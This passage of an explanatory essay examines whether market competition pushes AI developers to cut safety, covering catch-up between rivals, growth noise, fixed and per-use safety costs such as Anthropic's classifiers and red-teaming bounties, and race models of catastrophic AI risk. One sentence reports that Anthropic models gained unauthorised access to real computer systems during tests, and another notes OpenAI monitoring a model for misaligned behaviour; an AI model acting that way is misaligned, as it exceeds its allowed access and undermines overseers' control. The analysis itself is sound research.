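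On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, is the core of its business plan and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Companies list dangers in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and this prospectus also promotes a plan that investors may find exciting, so it is weak evidence that a is positive. It is better evidence of pressure to imitate, since a company that believes it must automate its research to survive has a strong motive to match rivals who do.

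Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company is holding back. In an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, he compared progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200. He said Anthropic chooses to drive at 90 and spends the surplus on building the model properly. If that were literally true, Anthropic's safety cost would be far larger than Careful's. METR's estimate that the pace has doubled has a wide enough range to be compatible with the 90, but the 200 is Amodei's own figure.

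### How followers catch up

Rivals are also using AI to speed up their research. A chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from near zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. If Careful and Quick both automate their research, both speed up, and only the difference between their speedups affects their shares.

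Followers can also imitate the leader. The experiments that use most of a developer's computing power include many failures, and a rival that learns which ideas worked can skip the rest. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called *distillation*, without knowing how the better model works. Staff who change companies take their know-how with them. All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the company they started reached a market value of $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading.

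Catch-up seems to have been strong until at least early 2026. In March, Stanford HAI (2026) found four companies within 25 points of one another on the Arena leaderboard, which rates models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points, so voters would choose its model over OpenAI's about 53% of the time. The best open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, was only 3.3% behind the leader. If a had been 0.5 for several years, a 10% lead would have grown to more than 50% in three years, so such a close field would be surprising. However, the ratings measure quality, not size, and voters may not notice differences that matter in difficult research.

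Anthropic is now trying to slow this catch-up. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, also cites commercial sensitivity and says that publishing the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, rivals who knew the details could copy much of Anthropic's advantage.

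Keeping a model inside the company blocks another route to catching up, because rivals can't distil a model they can't query. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind the speed-up were unreleased. Public leaderboards don't include unreleased models, so the leader may be further ahead than the March ratings suggest. The longer developers use their best models privately before selling them, the weaker catch-up becomes and the more likely a is to turn positive.

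## How much do luck and noise decide when only a few firms compete?

Careful and Quick have grown at steady rates so far, so the safety cost has decided which of them ends up larger. Real companies' growth varies widely from year to year, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. When only a few firms compete, that variation can hide a small growth gap for decades.

### Drift in small populations

Biologists call the effect of chance on a population's genes *drift*. Suppose half the animals in a population carry one variant of a gene, half carry another, and neither variant affects survival. Some animals happen to leave more offspring than others, so the proportions change randomly from one generation to the next until one variant disappears. This happens faster in a small population than in a large one, where the effects of chance on individual animals mostly cancel out.

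Natural selection adds a steady push. Let one variant reduce its carriers' expected offspring by a fraction s, and let it start in half of a population of N organisms that carry one copy of each gene. By a standard approximation, the harmful variant eventually takes over with probability

1/(1 + eᴺˢ).

If s is 0.04, that probability is about 40% in a population of 10, 2% in a population of 100, and practically zero in a population of 1,000. Chance generally outweighs selection when s is well below 1/N, so selection in a small population can only remove fairly large disadvantages. By analogy, a market with few firms might never eliminate a cheap precaution, even if it punished an expensive one.

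The analogy fails if we just count firms. A thousand animals each have more or less independent luck, but a company's million customers do not, because one bad product affects them all. To know how much luck matters among firms, we have to measure how much their growth varies.

Lost practices are also easier to recover than lost gene variants. Once drift has removed a variant, only a mutation or a newcomer can bring it back. But Careful can restore a precaution it dropped last year, and a government can require one that every firm has dropped. A firm's conduct can also change how much chance affects its results. If Quick tests less, its results may become more erratic as well as better on average, whereas drift affects the carriers of both variants equally.

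### Adding noise to the two-firm example

As before, x is the natural logarithm of the ratio of Careful's size to Quick's. If we ignore feedback, x falls each year by the growth gap s and also moves up or down by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. In about two years out of three, luck changes the ratio by a factor of less than 1.65 in either direction.

After T years the trend has lowered x by sT. The random part has a standard deviation of 0.5√T, which grows more slowly because good and bad years partly cancel. If the firms start at the same size and each year's luck is normally distributed and independent of the last, the probability that Careful is ahead after T years is

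Φ(−s√T/0.5),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The trend equals one standard deviation of the noise when T = (0.5/s)².

| Growth gap s | Chance that Careful is ahead after 5 years | After 20 years | Years until the trend equals the noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 43% | 36% | 156 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 19% | 25 |
| 0.4 | 4% | Under 0.1% | 1.6 |

Without noise, a growth gap of 0.04 leaves Careful with 45% of the market after five years. With noise, its share has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 21% and 71%, so predicting which firm will be larger is little better than a coin toss. But with a growth gap of 0.4, Quick roughly triples its revenue in a year when Careful doubles its own, and luck rarely makes up for that over five years.

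The assumed standard deviation of 0.5 is towards the high end for ordinary industries. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, studied 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the UK and the US between 2000 and 2007. Within industries, the standard deviation of yearly sales growth averaged from about 20% in France to 40% in the UK. If two firms' luck is independent, the standard deviation of the difference in their growth is then between 0.28 and 0.57. Some of this spread comes from lasting differences between firms rather than luck, so the true noise is smaller. But halving the assumed standard deviation to 0.25 only lowers Careful's chance of being ahead after five years, with a growth gap of 0.04, from 43% to 36%, and the trend still takes 39 years to equal the noise.

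AI companies probably vary more. Benjamin Todd's estimates of revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic imply a difference in logarithmic growth of about 1, roughly 25 times the growth gap of 0.04. Much of that difference may reflect better products rather than luck, but anyone trying to detect the effect of safety costs would have to separate it from the effect of better products as well as from luck.

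### How strong is selection in measured industries?

Productivity differs widely between firms in the same industry, although strict market selection would have forced the less efficient ones to close or catch up. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that in a typical narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. The ratio averages more than five in China and India, and Fox and Smeets found an average of 3.27 across eight Danish manufacturing and service industries.

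These gaps tend to last. In the estimates that Syverson collects, a plant that is 10% more productive than its competitors this year will on average be 6% to 8% more productive next year. A firm that gives up 5% of its revenue for safety could presumably survive in an industry with gaps of this size. But Syverson also reports that more productive firms are more likely to survive, whatever the country, period or industry. So the market favors efficient firms, but too weakly or slowly to remove the less efficient ones.

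A firm's survival depends on demand as well as efficiency. Most studies measure output by revenue, so a plant that can charge high prices looks productive even if it wastes materials. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) examines industries where each producer's prices and quantities can be observed separately. Producers that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less, so revenue understated their advantage. Earlier studies had therefore confused the opposing effects of efficiency and demand on survival, and underestimated both.

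Careful's safety cost makes it less efficient, but selection works on profit, and strong demand for its product could keep it more profitable than Quick. At the same time, selection may be stronger than the older revenue-based studies suggest.

Winter and Nelson's retained-earnings models link efficiency to margins and margins to growth. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues tested both links in *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), using records on French manufacturers from 1989 to 2004 and Italian ones from 1991 to 2004. All the firms had at least 20 employees, and the analysis mostly covered narrow industries with at least 100 firms in each year.

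The link from efficiency to margins was strong. Differences in output per worker accounted for 35% of the variation in profitability in the average Italian industry and 42% in the average French one. The link from margins to growth was much weaker. Bottazzi and colleagues estimate that margins accounted for about 5% of the variation in yearly growth in most industries, although the averages of their measure are higher, at 10% in Italy and 7% in France.

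An effect that explains only a small share of the variation can still matter over time. In machine tools, sales grew about 0.65 points faster in Italy and 1.1 points faster in France for each extra percentage point of margin. At those rates, a safety cost of five points would slow growth by 3 to 6 points a year, which is close to the growth gap of 0.04 in the earlier example. On this reading, the example's trend was about right, but it left out much of the noise.

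The yearly link between margins and growth may owe little to reinvested profit, which would weaken the selection argument. A good year for sales can itself raise a firm's margin, because some of its costs stay fixed. When Bottazzi and colleagues averaged each firm's figures over four or five years, efficiency accounted for only 3% to 4% of the variation in growth, and in about half the industries they couldn't distinguish its effect from zero. Averaging reduces yearly noise, so it should have made any steady effect easier to see.

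Their method compares each firm with itself in other years, though, so it mostly ignores differences that last throughout the period, such as a permanent safety cost. Dosi and colleagues made this criticism and used a method that includes lasting differences. They found that productivity accounted for 14% to 19% of the variation in growth in the median industry, depending on the country. Almost all of that came from changes in firms' productivity, and almost none from lasting productivity differences between competitors.

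If AI developers behaved like these manufacturers, Careful might grow more slowly than Quick while adding a new precaution, then grow about as fast even though it was still paying for the precaution. It would fall somewhat behind once, rather than further behind every year. The results for the US and the UK resembled those for France and Germany, so competition was not clearly fiercer in the more market-oriented economies.

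We can learn little from either study about firms that closed. Bottazzi and colleagues could not study exit with the French and Italian records, and Dosi and colleagues could not distinguish a firm that had shut down from one with missing accounts. A firm with high costs may grow at a normal rate until it runs out of money. Syverson's finding on survival suggests that selection works partly through such closures, which do not show up in the growth rates of surviving firms.

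### Few firms, few trials

When only a few companies compete, a single event can outweigh years of safety costs. With a growth gap of 0.04, a product success that doubled Careful's sales would make up for about 17 years of falling behind Quick. A lawsuit that cost Quick a fifth of its revenue would offset between five and six years. If one company's founders fell out and a tenth of its business moved to an equally large rival, the two companies' relative sizes would shift by about the same amount as in five years of the growth gap. With hundreds of firms, such events would hit careful and careless companies about equally often and mostly cancel out, but with two firms they may decide the outcome.

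As in Borel's coin-tossing example, a lead that comes from luck tends to last. If neither firm has any advantage, the firm that leads after one year will also lead after five years 65% of the time. Feedback that amplifies early luck would raise that figure.

So a careful firm's success can be strong evidence against the claim that safety is ruinous, but it is very weak evidence against the claim that safety is a modest handicap. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that safety creates a growth gap of 0.04 and that it creates none. If Careful is ahead after five years, he should lower the probability of a gap from 50% to 46%. If the gap he has in mind is 0.4, the same result should lower it to 7%.

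A careful firm's failure to lead is just as ambiguous, particularly if it is the only careful firm. With one Careful, four Quicks and a growth gap of 0.04, Careful would lead after five years about 15% of the time. With no safety cost, it would lead 20% of the time. A Quick would usually lead in either case, so seeing one in front is weak evidence that safety held Careful back.

A researcher could detect the 0.04 growth gap sooner by observing more firms. An estimate two standard errors from zero would require about 625 years of data on one pair of firms, or five years of data on 125 independent pairs. Frontier AI has far fewer developers than that, and their fortunes aren't independent, since a chip shortage or a loss of investor confidence affects several of them at once.

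### Selection inside firms

Defenders of the selection argument can reply that the selection that matters happens inside companies. A developer runs many projects, and its managers give larger budgets to the successful ones and promote the people who led them. Other teams then copy the successful projects' methods. If a precaution makes projects look slightly worse, it could disappear from the company long before it affects market share.

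The arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose a company can compare pairs of similar projects, one with an extra safety review and one without. The review lowers measured results by 0.04 on average, and the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 0.5, as it did for the two firms. The company would still need 625 comparisons to see the effect clearly, but at 200 a year it would have them in a little over three years. If money and promotions go to the projects that did better, reviews gradually become rarer even if nobody does the statistics or notices why.

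Manufacturing data fit the idea that most change happens inside firms. Dosi and colleagues split each industry's productivity growth into changes within firms and shifts of employment between them, much as the equation for elimination and imitation splits a change in average safety spending. Shifts between firms accounted for 10% of productivity growth in the median French industry, 9% in the US, 6% in the UK and minus 1% in Germany. The rest came from firms becoming more productive. However, those gains include the effects of new machines, inventions and everything else that firms learned, so they are weak evidence that selection worked through budgets and promotions. Safety practices may also change in different ways from productivity.

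Selection inside a company also depends on what its managers reward. If they judge teams by launch dates, a review that delays a launch will count against the team even if it saves the company money later. If they refuse to promote anyone who skips a review, selection protects the review. Edith Penrose's objection applies more strongly here than to markets, because particular people choose the criteria and can change them.

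Managers see the cost of a delay within weeks but may never learn of an accident that testing prevented. They will therefore tend to cut precautions against rare disasters, including some that would have paid for themselves. A market can similarly reward a faster, less careful firm until that firm has an accident.

Copying between companies favours carelessness less strongly than one might expect. If rivals copy whichever firm is ahead after five years, and the growth gap is 0.04, they will copy Careful 43% of the time. Copying favours carelessness more reliably when managers can see what an individual precaution costs and copy the decision to drop it.

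The internal route probably works best on routine precautions, such as an extra code review or a standard set of tests, because a company repeats them often enough to compare results. Decisions about the most expensive precautions come up less often. A developer may release only a few major models a year, and each differs from the last in many ways, so its managers cannot easily tell how much a two-month delay hurt the business. They have about as few trials to learn from as the market does.

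## Which safety costs get lighter as a developer grows?

In the earlier examples, Careful's safety cost was the same percentage of its revenue at any size. Real safety costs scale differently depending on when a developer has to pay them. Fixed costs, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities, arise once per model or once per year. Per-use costs, such as running a filter over each reply, arise every time the model answers a customer. A developer that delays a release for safety reasons also loses the revenue it would have earned by releasing sooner.

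Leaving delay aside for now, let F be yearly fixed costs, R yearly revenue, and v per-use costs as a share of revenue. The burden as a share of revenue is then

F/R + v.

As an invented example, suppose fixed safety work costs $300 million a year, serving customers costs half of revenue, and safeguards add 5% to the cost of serving customers. Then v is 2.5% of revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Fixed work | Per-use safeguards | Total burden |
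| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 30% | 2.5% | 32.5% |
| $5 billion | 6% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| $12 billion | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| $35 billion | 0.9% | 2.5% | 3.4% |

The largest firm in the table is about the size of Anthropic, which had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A developer that would earn a 5% margin without safety costs needs $12 billion in revenue to afford this programme, while one that would earn 30% needs about $1.1 billion.

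Growth reduces the burden only if revenue grows faster than fixed safety costs, F. If revenue starts at $1 billion and triples every year while F stays constant, the burden falls from 32.5% to 3.6% in three years. If F also triples every year, the burden stays at 32.5%. More capable models probably need more testing, so F is unlikely to stay constant.

### Cohen and Klepper's cost-spreading argument

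In *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, Cohen and Klepper (1996) presented a simple model in which size helps a firm do research, because a large firm spreads the cost of a discovery over more sales. The model fits the long-known findings that larger firms do more research but get fewer innovations per research dollar, from which many economists had concluded that size gives no advantage.

Suppose three research projects cost $10 million each and would raise a firm's yearly profit by 2%, 0.5% and 0.1% of its revenue. A firm with revenue of $1 billion would gain $20 million, $5 million and $1 million a year, so if it wants its money back within a year, it would fund only the first project. A firm with revenue of $35 billion would gain $700 million, $175 million and $35 million, so it would fund all three. The larger firm's average project adds less profit as a share of revenue than the smaller firm's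 only project, but the larger firm makes far more money from its research.

The argument assumes that a firm profits from a discovery mainly by using it in its own products, and that the discovery won't quickly make a small firm large. In a companion paper, *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries* (1996), Cohen and Klepper argue that these assumptions hold better for improvements in production methods than for new products, because such improvements are harder to sell separately and lead to less growth.

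Much safety work resembles those production improvements. The results of evaluating a new model apply to every copy the developer runs, whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. The same is true of *red-teaming*, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and of *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. Cost-spreading explains why a large developer can do this work cheaply relative to its sales, but not why it would choose to. In Cohen and Klepper's model, the firm does research because it is profitable. If most of the benefit of safety work goes to people who never buy the product, even a very large developer may lack a commercial reason to do it.

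A large firm also doesn't necessarily spend a smaller percentage of its revenue on research. *Firm Size and R&D Intensity* (Cohen, Levin and Mowery, 1987) found that a business unit's size affected whether it did any research, but not the share of revenue it spent on research if it did. The size of the unit and of its parent firm together explained less than 1% of the variation in that share, while differences between industries explained nearly half. Larger firms seem to have used their advantage to do more research instead of saving the money. If Careful does the same with safety, it will do more safety work as it grows but spend about the same share of its revenue on it.

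Large firms may also pay less for the same work. *R&D Costs, Innovative Output and Firm Size in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1995) used a survey of 12 American drug companies and found that the research cost per approved drug was lower at larger firms. Drug companies are a useful comparison because they have to test for safety before they can sell, but 12 is a small sample.

### What fixed safety work costs

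Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that look for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test an early version, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would reliably defeat it. They estimate that the attackers spent about 4,720 hours trying. At an assumed $200 an hour, this work would cost less than $1 million, or under 0.1% of revenue even for the smallest firm in the table.

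So paying people to attack a system probably isn't what makes safety unaffordable for a small developer. Specialist staff and computing power are likely to cost more. The paper on the next version of the classifiers lists 29 authors, all at Anthropic.

Anthropic has also estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing power in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Within research that AI agents carried out, the share was 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of the safety work counted. Anthropic calls the figures conservative because, as The Indian Express reports, it put work that advanced safety and capability equally in the capability category.

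The 6% is a share of research computing only. If research used two thirds of Anthropic's computing power and serving customers used the rest, safety research would come to 4% of the total. The figure also leaves out salaries, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. Anthropic took the measurement itself, and it covers only one week, so it can't show whether the share has risen or fallen as the company has grown. Anthropic's share prospectus calls safety "resource-intensive" but gives no amount, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

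The counting rule matters because a developer could make its safety share look larger by reclassifying work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log every computing job so that auditors can separate capabilities research from other uses. They think that even with extra precautions, auditors could be wrong by about 6% if companies were determined to mislead them. That error could be as large as the entire safety share that Anthropic reports.

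If Anthropic deliberately kept safety at 6% of research computing, the cost would grow with its research budget and F/R would not fall. F/R would fall only if Anthropic instead aimed for a particular standard of testing and the work needed to reach it grew more slowly than revenue.

### How research can shrink a per-use cost

Sharma and colleagues' first classifiers raised the computing cost of serving the model by 23.7% and the share of real traffic it refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing cost of their successor at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

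*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains where the saving came from. A replacement filter that read each answer together with the question was harder to fool but used 50% more computing power than the old one. The team then added a first-stage filter that needed less computing power, so that the replacement checked only about a tenth of the traffic. Finally, they made the first stage a *probe*, a simple calculation on numbers that the model already produces while writing its answer. The probe uses almost no extra computing power and sends about 5.5% of traffic on for a closer look. The finished system used 3.5% as much computing power as the old filter, and attackers found serious weaknesses less than a third as often.

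Anthropic's announcement also says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the system described in 2025 to 0.05% with the new one. In the paper's comparison, the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the fall in that test was only about a third.

In the earlier example, where serving costs are half of revenue, a 23.7% overhead would take 11.9% of revenue and a 1% overhead would take 0.5%. The reduction would save almost $4 billion a year for the firm with $35 billion of revenue and about $114 million for the firm with $1 billion. Per-use costs don't fall automatically as a developer grows, but a larger developer has more reason to pay for research that reduces them, which is Cohen and Klepper's argument applied to safety. The probe also builds on Anthropic's interpretability research, so some of Anthropic's spending on understanding its models later made them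 cheaper to protect.

Smaller developers can benefit from safety research done by others. Anthropic published its method, and others have released downloadable filters such as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which labels a prompt safe or unsafe and names the rule it may break. A small developer would still have to pay to run such a filter, and attackers could download it too and practise getting past it. Even so, safeguards developed by others lower F most for the firms least able to afford it.

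New abilities can also bring new per-use costs. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors its GPT-6 Astra model for misaligned behaviour whenever customers have it use tools, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power. A model that only answers questions doesn't need that monitoring. As developers sell more AI agents, v may rise again even if each filter becomes cheaper.

### Compliance costs by firm size

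Regulatory compliance costs offer a rough test of how safety costs vary with firm size. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) used data on occupations and their tasks to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance work. This share averaged between 1.34% and 3.33% from 2002 to 2014.

The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* reports that compliance costs, relative to a firm's wage bill, peak among firms with around 500 employees. Medium-sized firms bear costs 47% higher than small firms and 18% higher than large ones, so large firms bear about 25% more than small ones. If compliance were purely a fixed cost, the smallest firms would bear the highest percentage.

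Trebbi and colleagues suggest that fixed costs explain why the burden falls from medium to large firms. Small firms may have a lighter burden because many rules exempt them and regulators enforce the rest unevenly. AI laws have similar thresholds. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A developer that has just crossed such a threshold may carry the heaviest burden, because it has lost its exemption but doesn't yet have the revenue to spread the cost.

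The estimates leave out work that firms pay outsiders to do. A Cato Institute summary by the researchers cites surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. Because the estimates are based on wages, they also leave out computing power and delay, which matter more for AI.

Studies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, point more clearly towards an advantage for large firms. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of this change had faded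 by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones arrived.

Neither study measured compliance costs directly. Websites may have kept Google because they trusted it to obey the law, and some developers may have withdrawn apps that hardly anyone used. If customers or regulators start asking AI developers for proof of safety, a well-known developer could gain from the same kind of trust, whether or not it is more careful than its smaller rivals.

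### Why delay does not shrink with size

Suppose a new model will raise its developer's revenue by 20%, and extra testing delays its release by four weeks. A developer with yearly revenue of $1 billion loses about $15 million, and one with $35 billion loses about $540 million. Each loses 1.5% of a year's revenue, so delay behaves like v in the formula.

A delay may cost a leader a larger percentage of its revenue than it costs a follower. For example, a leader's new model might be the best on the market for twelve weeks, during which customers would pay extra for it. A four-week delay would shorten that period by a third unless rivals were late too. A follower's model wouldn't have earned that premium. How developers respond also depends on how close their rivals are.

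A large developer can shorten some delays by spending more, but only for tests that people can run at the same time. The later version of the classifiers went through about 1,736 hours of red-teaming. One person working full time would need most of a year to do that, but 44 people could do it in a week. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) describes changes the company made after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, including a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk training. A bigger budget can't shorten a pause like that if the engineers don't yet know what went wrong.

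Wang and Soni report that Anthropic says in its prospectus that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Anthropic also warns that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If a developer releases a model every 26 weeks, four weeks of testing take up 15% of the cycle, but that share rises to 31% if AI-assisted research cuts the cycle to 13 weeks.

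There is little public evidence of how much delays have cost. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei lists delaying the Mythos model and filtering biology questions very strictly among Anthropic's costly choices for safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. He doesn't estimate the lost revenue.

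### Do fixed costs protect careful firms or exclude small ones?

Fixed costs don't give Careful an advantage over a rival that refuses to pay them. If Careful and Quick both have revenue of $35 billion, Careful still spends 3.4% of its revenue on safety, while Quick spends nothing. If both would earn a 30% margin without safety costs and each reinvested dollar adds a dollar of yearly revenue, the growth gap is about 0.026. Careful has grown large enough to survive this handicap, but a rival that skips the safety work can undercut it whether that rival is small or large.

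Size does protect Careful from smaller developers that want to be equally careful. One with $1 billion in revenue would bear a burden of 32.5%, so it would lose money even if its margin were otherwise 30%. When safety work is voluntary, fixed costs therefore tend to keep out careful newcomers but not careless ones. They also create increasing returns among careful developers, because the largest can do the same safety work for a smaller share of its revenue and reinvest the difference.

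If a law makes every developer pay, small developers face the barrier whether or not they care about safety. Large developers gain protection from newcomers, which could give them rents to spend on further precautions. But the law would also protect Quick if it were large, and Quick could keep the money or spend it on a bigger model. Exempting small developers would lower the barrier but also let a small, capable developer skip the tests. Shared evaluations and free safeguards avoid that problem because they reduce F, so a careful newcomer needs less revenue to survive.

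## Do close rivals or distant followers cut more safety?

In some formal models close rivals cut more safety work, and in others distant followers do. A four-week delay hurts a developer most when its nearest rival is about four weeks behind, so close rivals might cut the most. A developer that is well behind will probably lose anyway, and it may take risks that a leader would refuse. The models differ in what a follower can still win and whose mistakes cause harm.

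### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference because their systems arrive too late.

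A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. If the leader wins with safety s, the second team can expect a payoff of s(1 − e). To win instead, the second team must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

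s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, capped at 1. This is the most safety it can choose without tempting the second team to overtake, and any less would add needless risk.

| Leader's gap over the second team | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
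| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Capability and safety use the same scale, so a leader with a capability lead of 1 can take every precaution and still match a rival that takes none. Evenly matched teams take no precautions. With e = 0.5, each team would rather see the other win safely than face the disaster that follows, but a team that takes more precautions than its rival loses the race.

This model shows how one company's safety would change with its position. A company with a comfortable lead can behave like Careful, and the same company might behave like Quick once a rival catches up. The model can't explain why Careful and Quick differ, because all its teams want the same things.

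### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't even know that. If capabilities range evenly from 0 to 2 and e is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
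| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability or its rivals' can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race, so on average the cut gains it little. A team that can see a rival just behind it knows exactly how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead. In this model, having no information is always at least as safe as having private information, where each team knows only its own capability, or full information, where each team knows everyone's. Full information is safer than private information when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little, but the order can reverse under other conditions.

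Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Overall, in their model, public information is safer than private information unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning.

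In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the developer with the highest score always wins. The market for AI models has not worked like that so far. Customers divide their spending among several developers, and a company with a slightly worse model still earns billions. But if AI-assisted research let the leading developer keep extending its lead, a small lead could matter much more, and publishing detailed comparisons of capability would become more dangerous.

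Extra teams usually add danger too, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability when there are more teams. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than precautions. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With e at 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

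Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms with a different model. Firms in their model divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Merging firms can therefore reduce the existential risk, but it could also leave a single company with too much power.

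### Followers that give up and followers that gamble

Competition also puts the pressure on close rivals in a well-known model of ordinary innovation. In Aghion, Bloom and colleagues' *Competition and innovation* (2005), tougher competition encourages firms that are level with each other to innovate and discourages those that are behind.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm with a clear lead earns 100 a year and its laggard earns nothing. Two level firms earn 40 each if competition is mild and only 10 each if it is fierce. Pulling ahead therefore gains a level firm 60 when competition is mild and 90 when it is fierce. A laggard has to catch up before it can overtake, and catching up gains it 40 when competition is mild but only 10 when it is fierce. Fierce competition thus gives level firms more reason to pull ahead and laggards less reason to catch up.

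Aghion and colleagues tested the model on British firms' patents in the United States. Innovation first rose with competition and then fell, as the model predicts. In the published version, they also found that the distance between leaders and followers grew as competition increased.

How this applies to AI depends on what counts as innovation. If faster progress in capability uses up staff and computing power that would have gone to safety, close rivals will cut safety, and developers too far behind to catch up will have less reason to. But if customers pay for reliability, a safer model is a way to pull ahead, and close rivals should invest more in safety. We can't tell from the patent data which reading is right, and the data don't measure harm to people who never buy the product.

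*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the clearest reason to worry about followers. It models two states that can deploy a risky military technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. Each state's knowledge grows randomly over time, and each can deploy either the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one that it understands better. Losing the race is bad, but a disaster is worse and harms both states.

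A simplified version with invented numbers shows the laggard's choice. Suppose a disaster would do it 100 units of harm and losing the race would do it 60. If it waits, the leader wins and the laggard suffers 60. If it deploys its best technology now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing anyway. The expected harm from deploying is 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 50, so it deploys. If losing did only 30 units of harm, the expected harm from deploying would be 35 and it would wait. It would also wait if it were so far behind that deploying gave it only a 5% chance of winning and the same 20% chance of disaster, because the expected harm would then be 65.

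A follower is therefore most dangerous when it hates losing and still has a decent chance of winning. If it catches up, the risk can fall, because it then understands its older technology well enough to deploy it more safely. The follower can also make the leader more reckless, since the leader may deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. When enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the result reverses and a close race is more dangerous.

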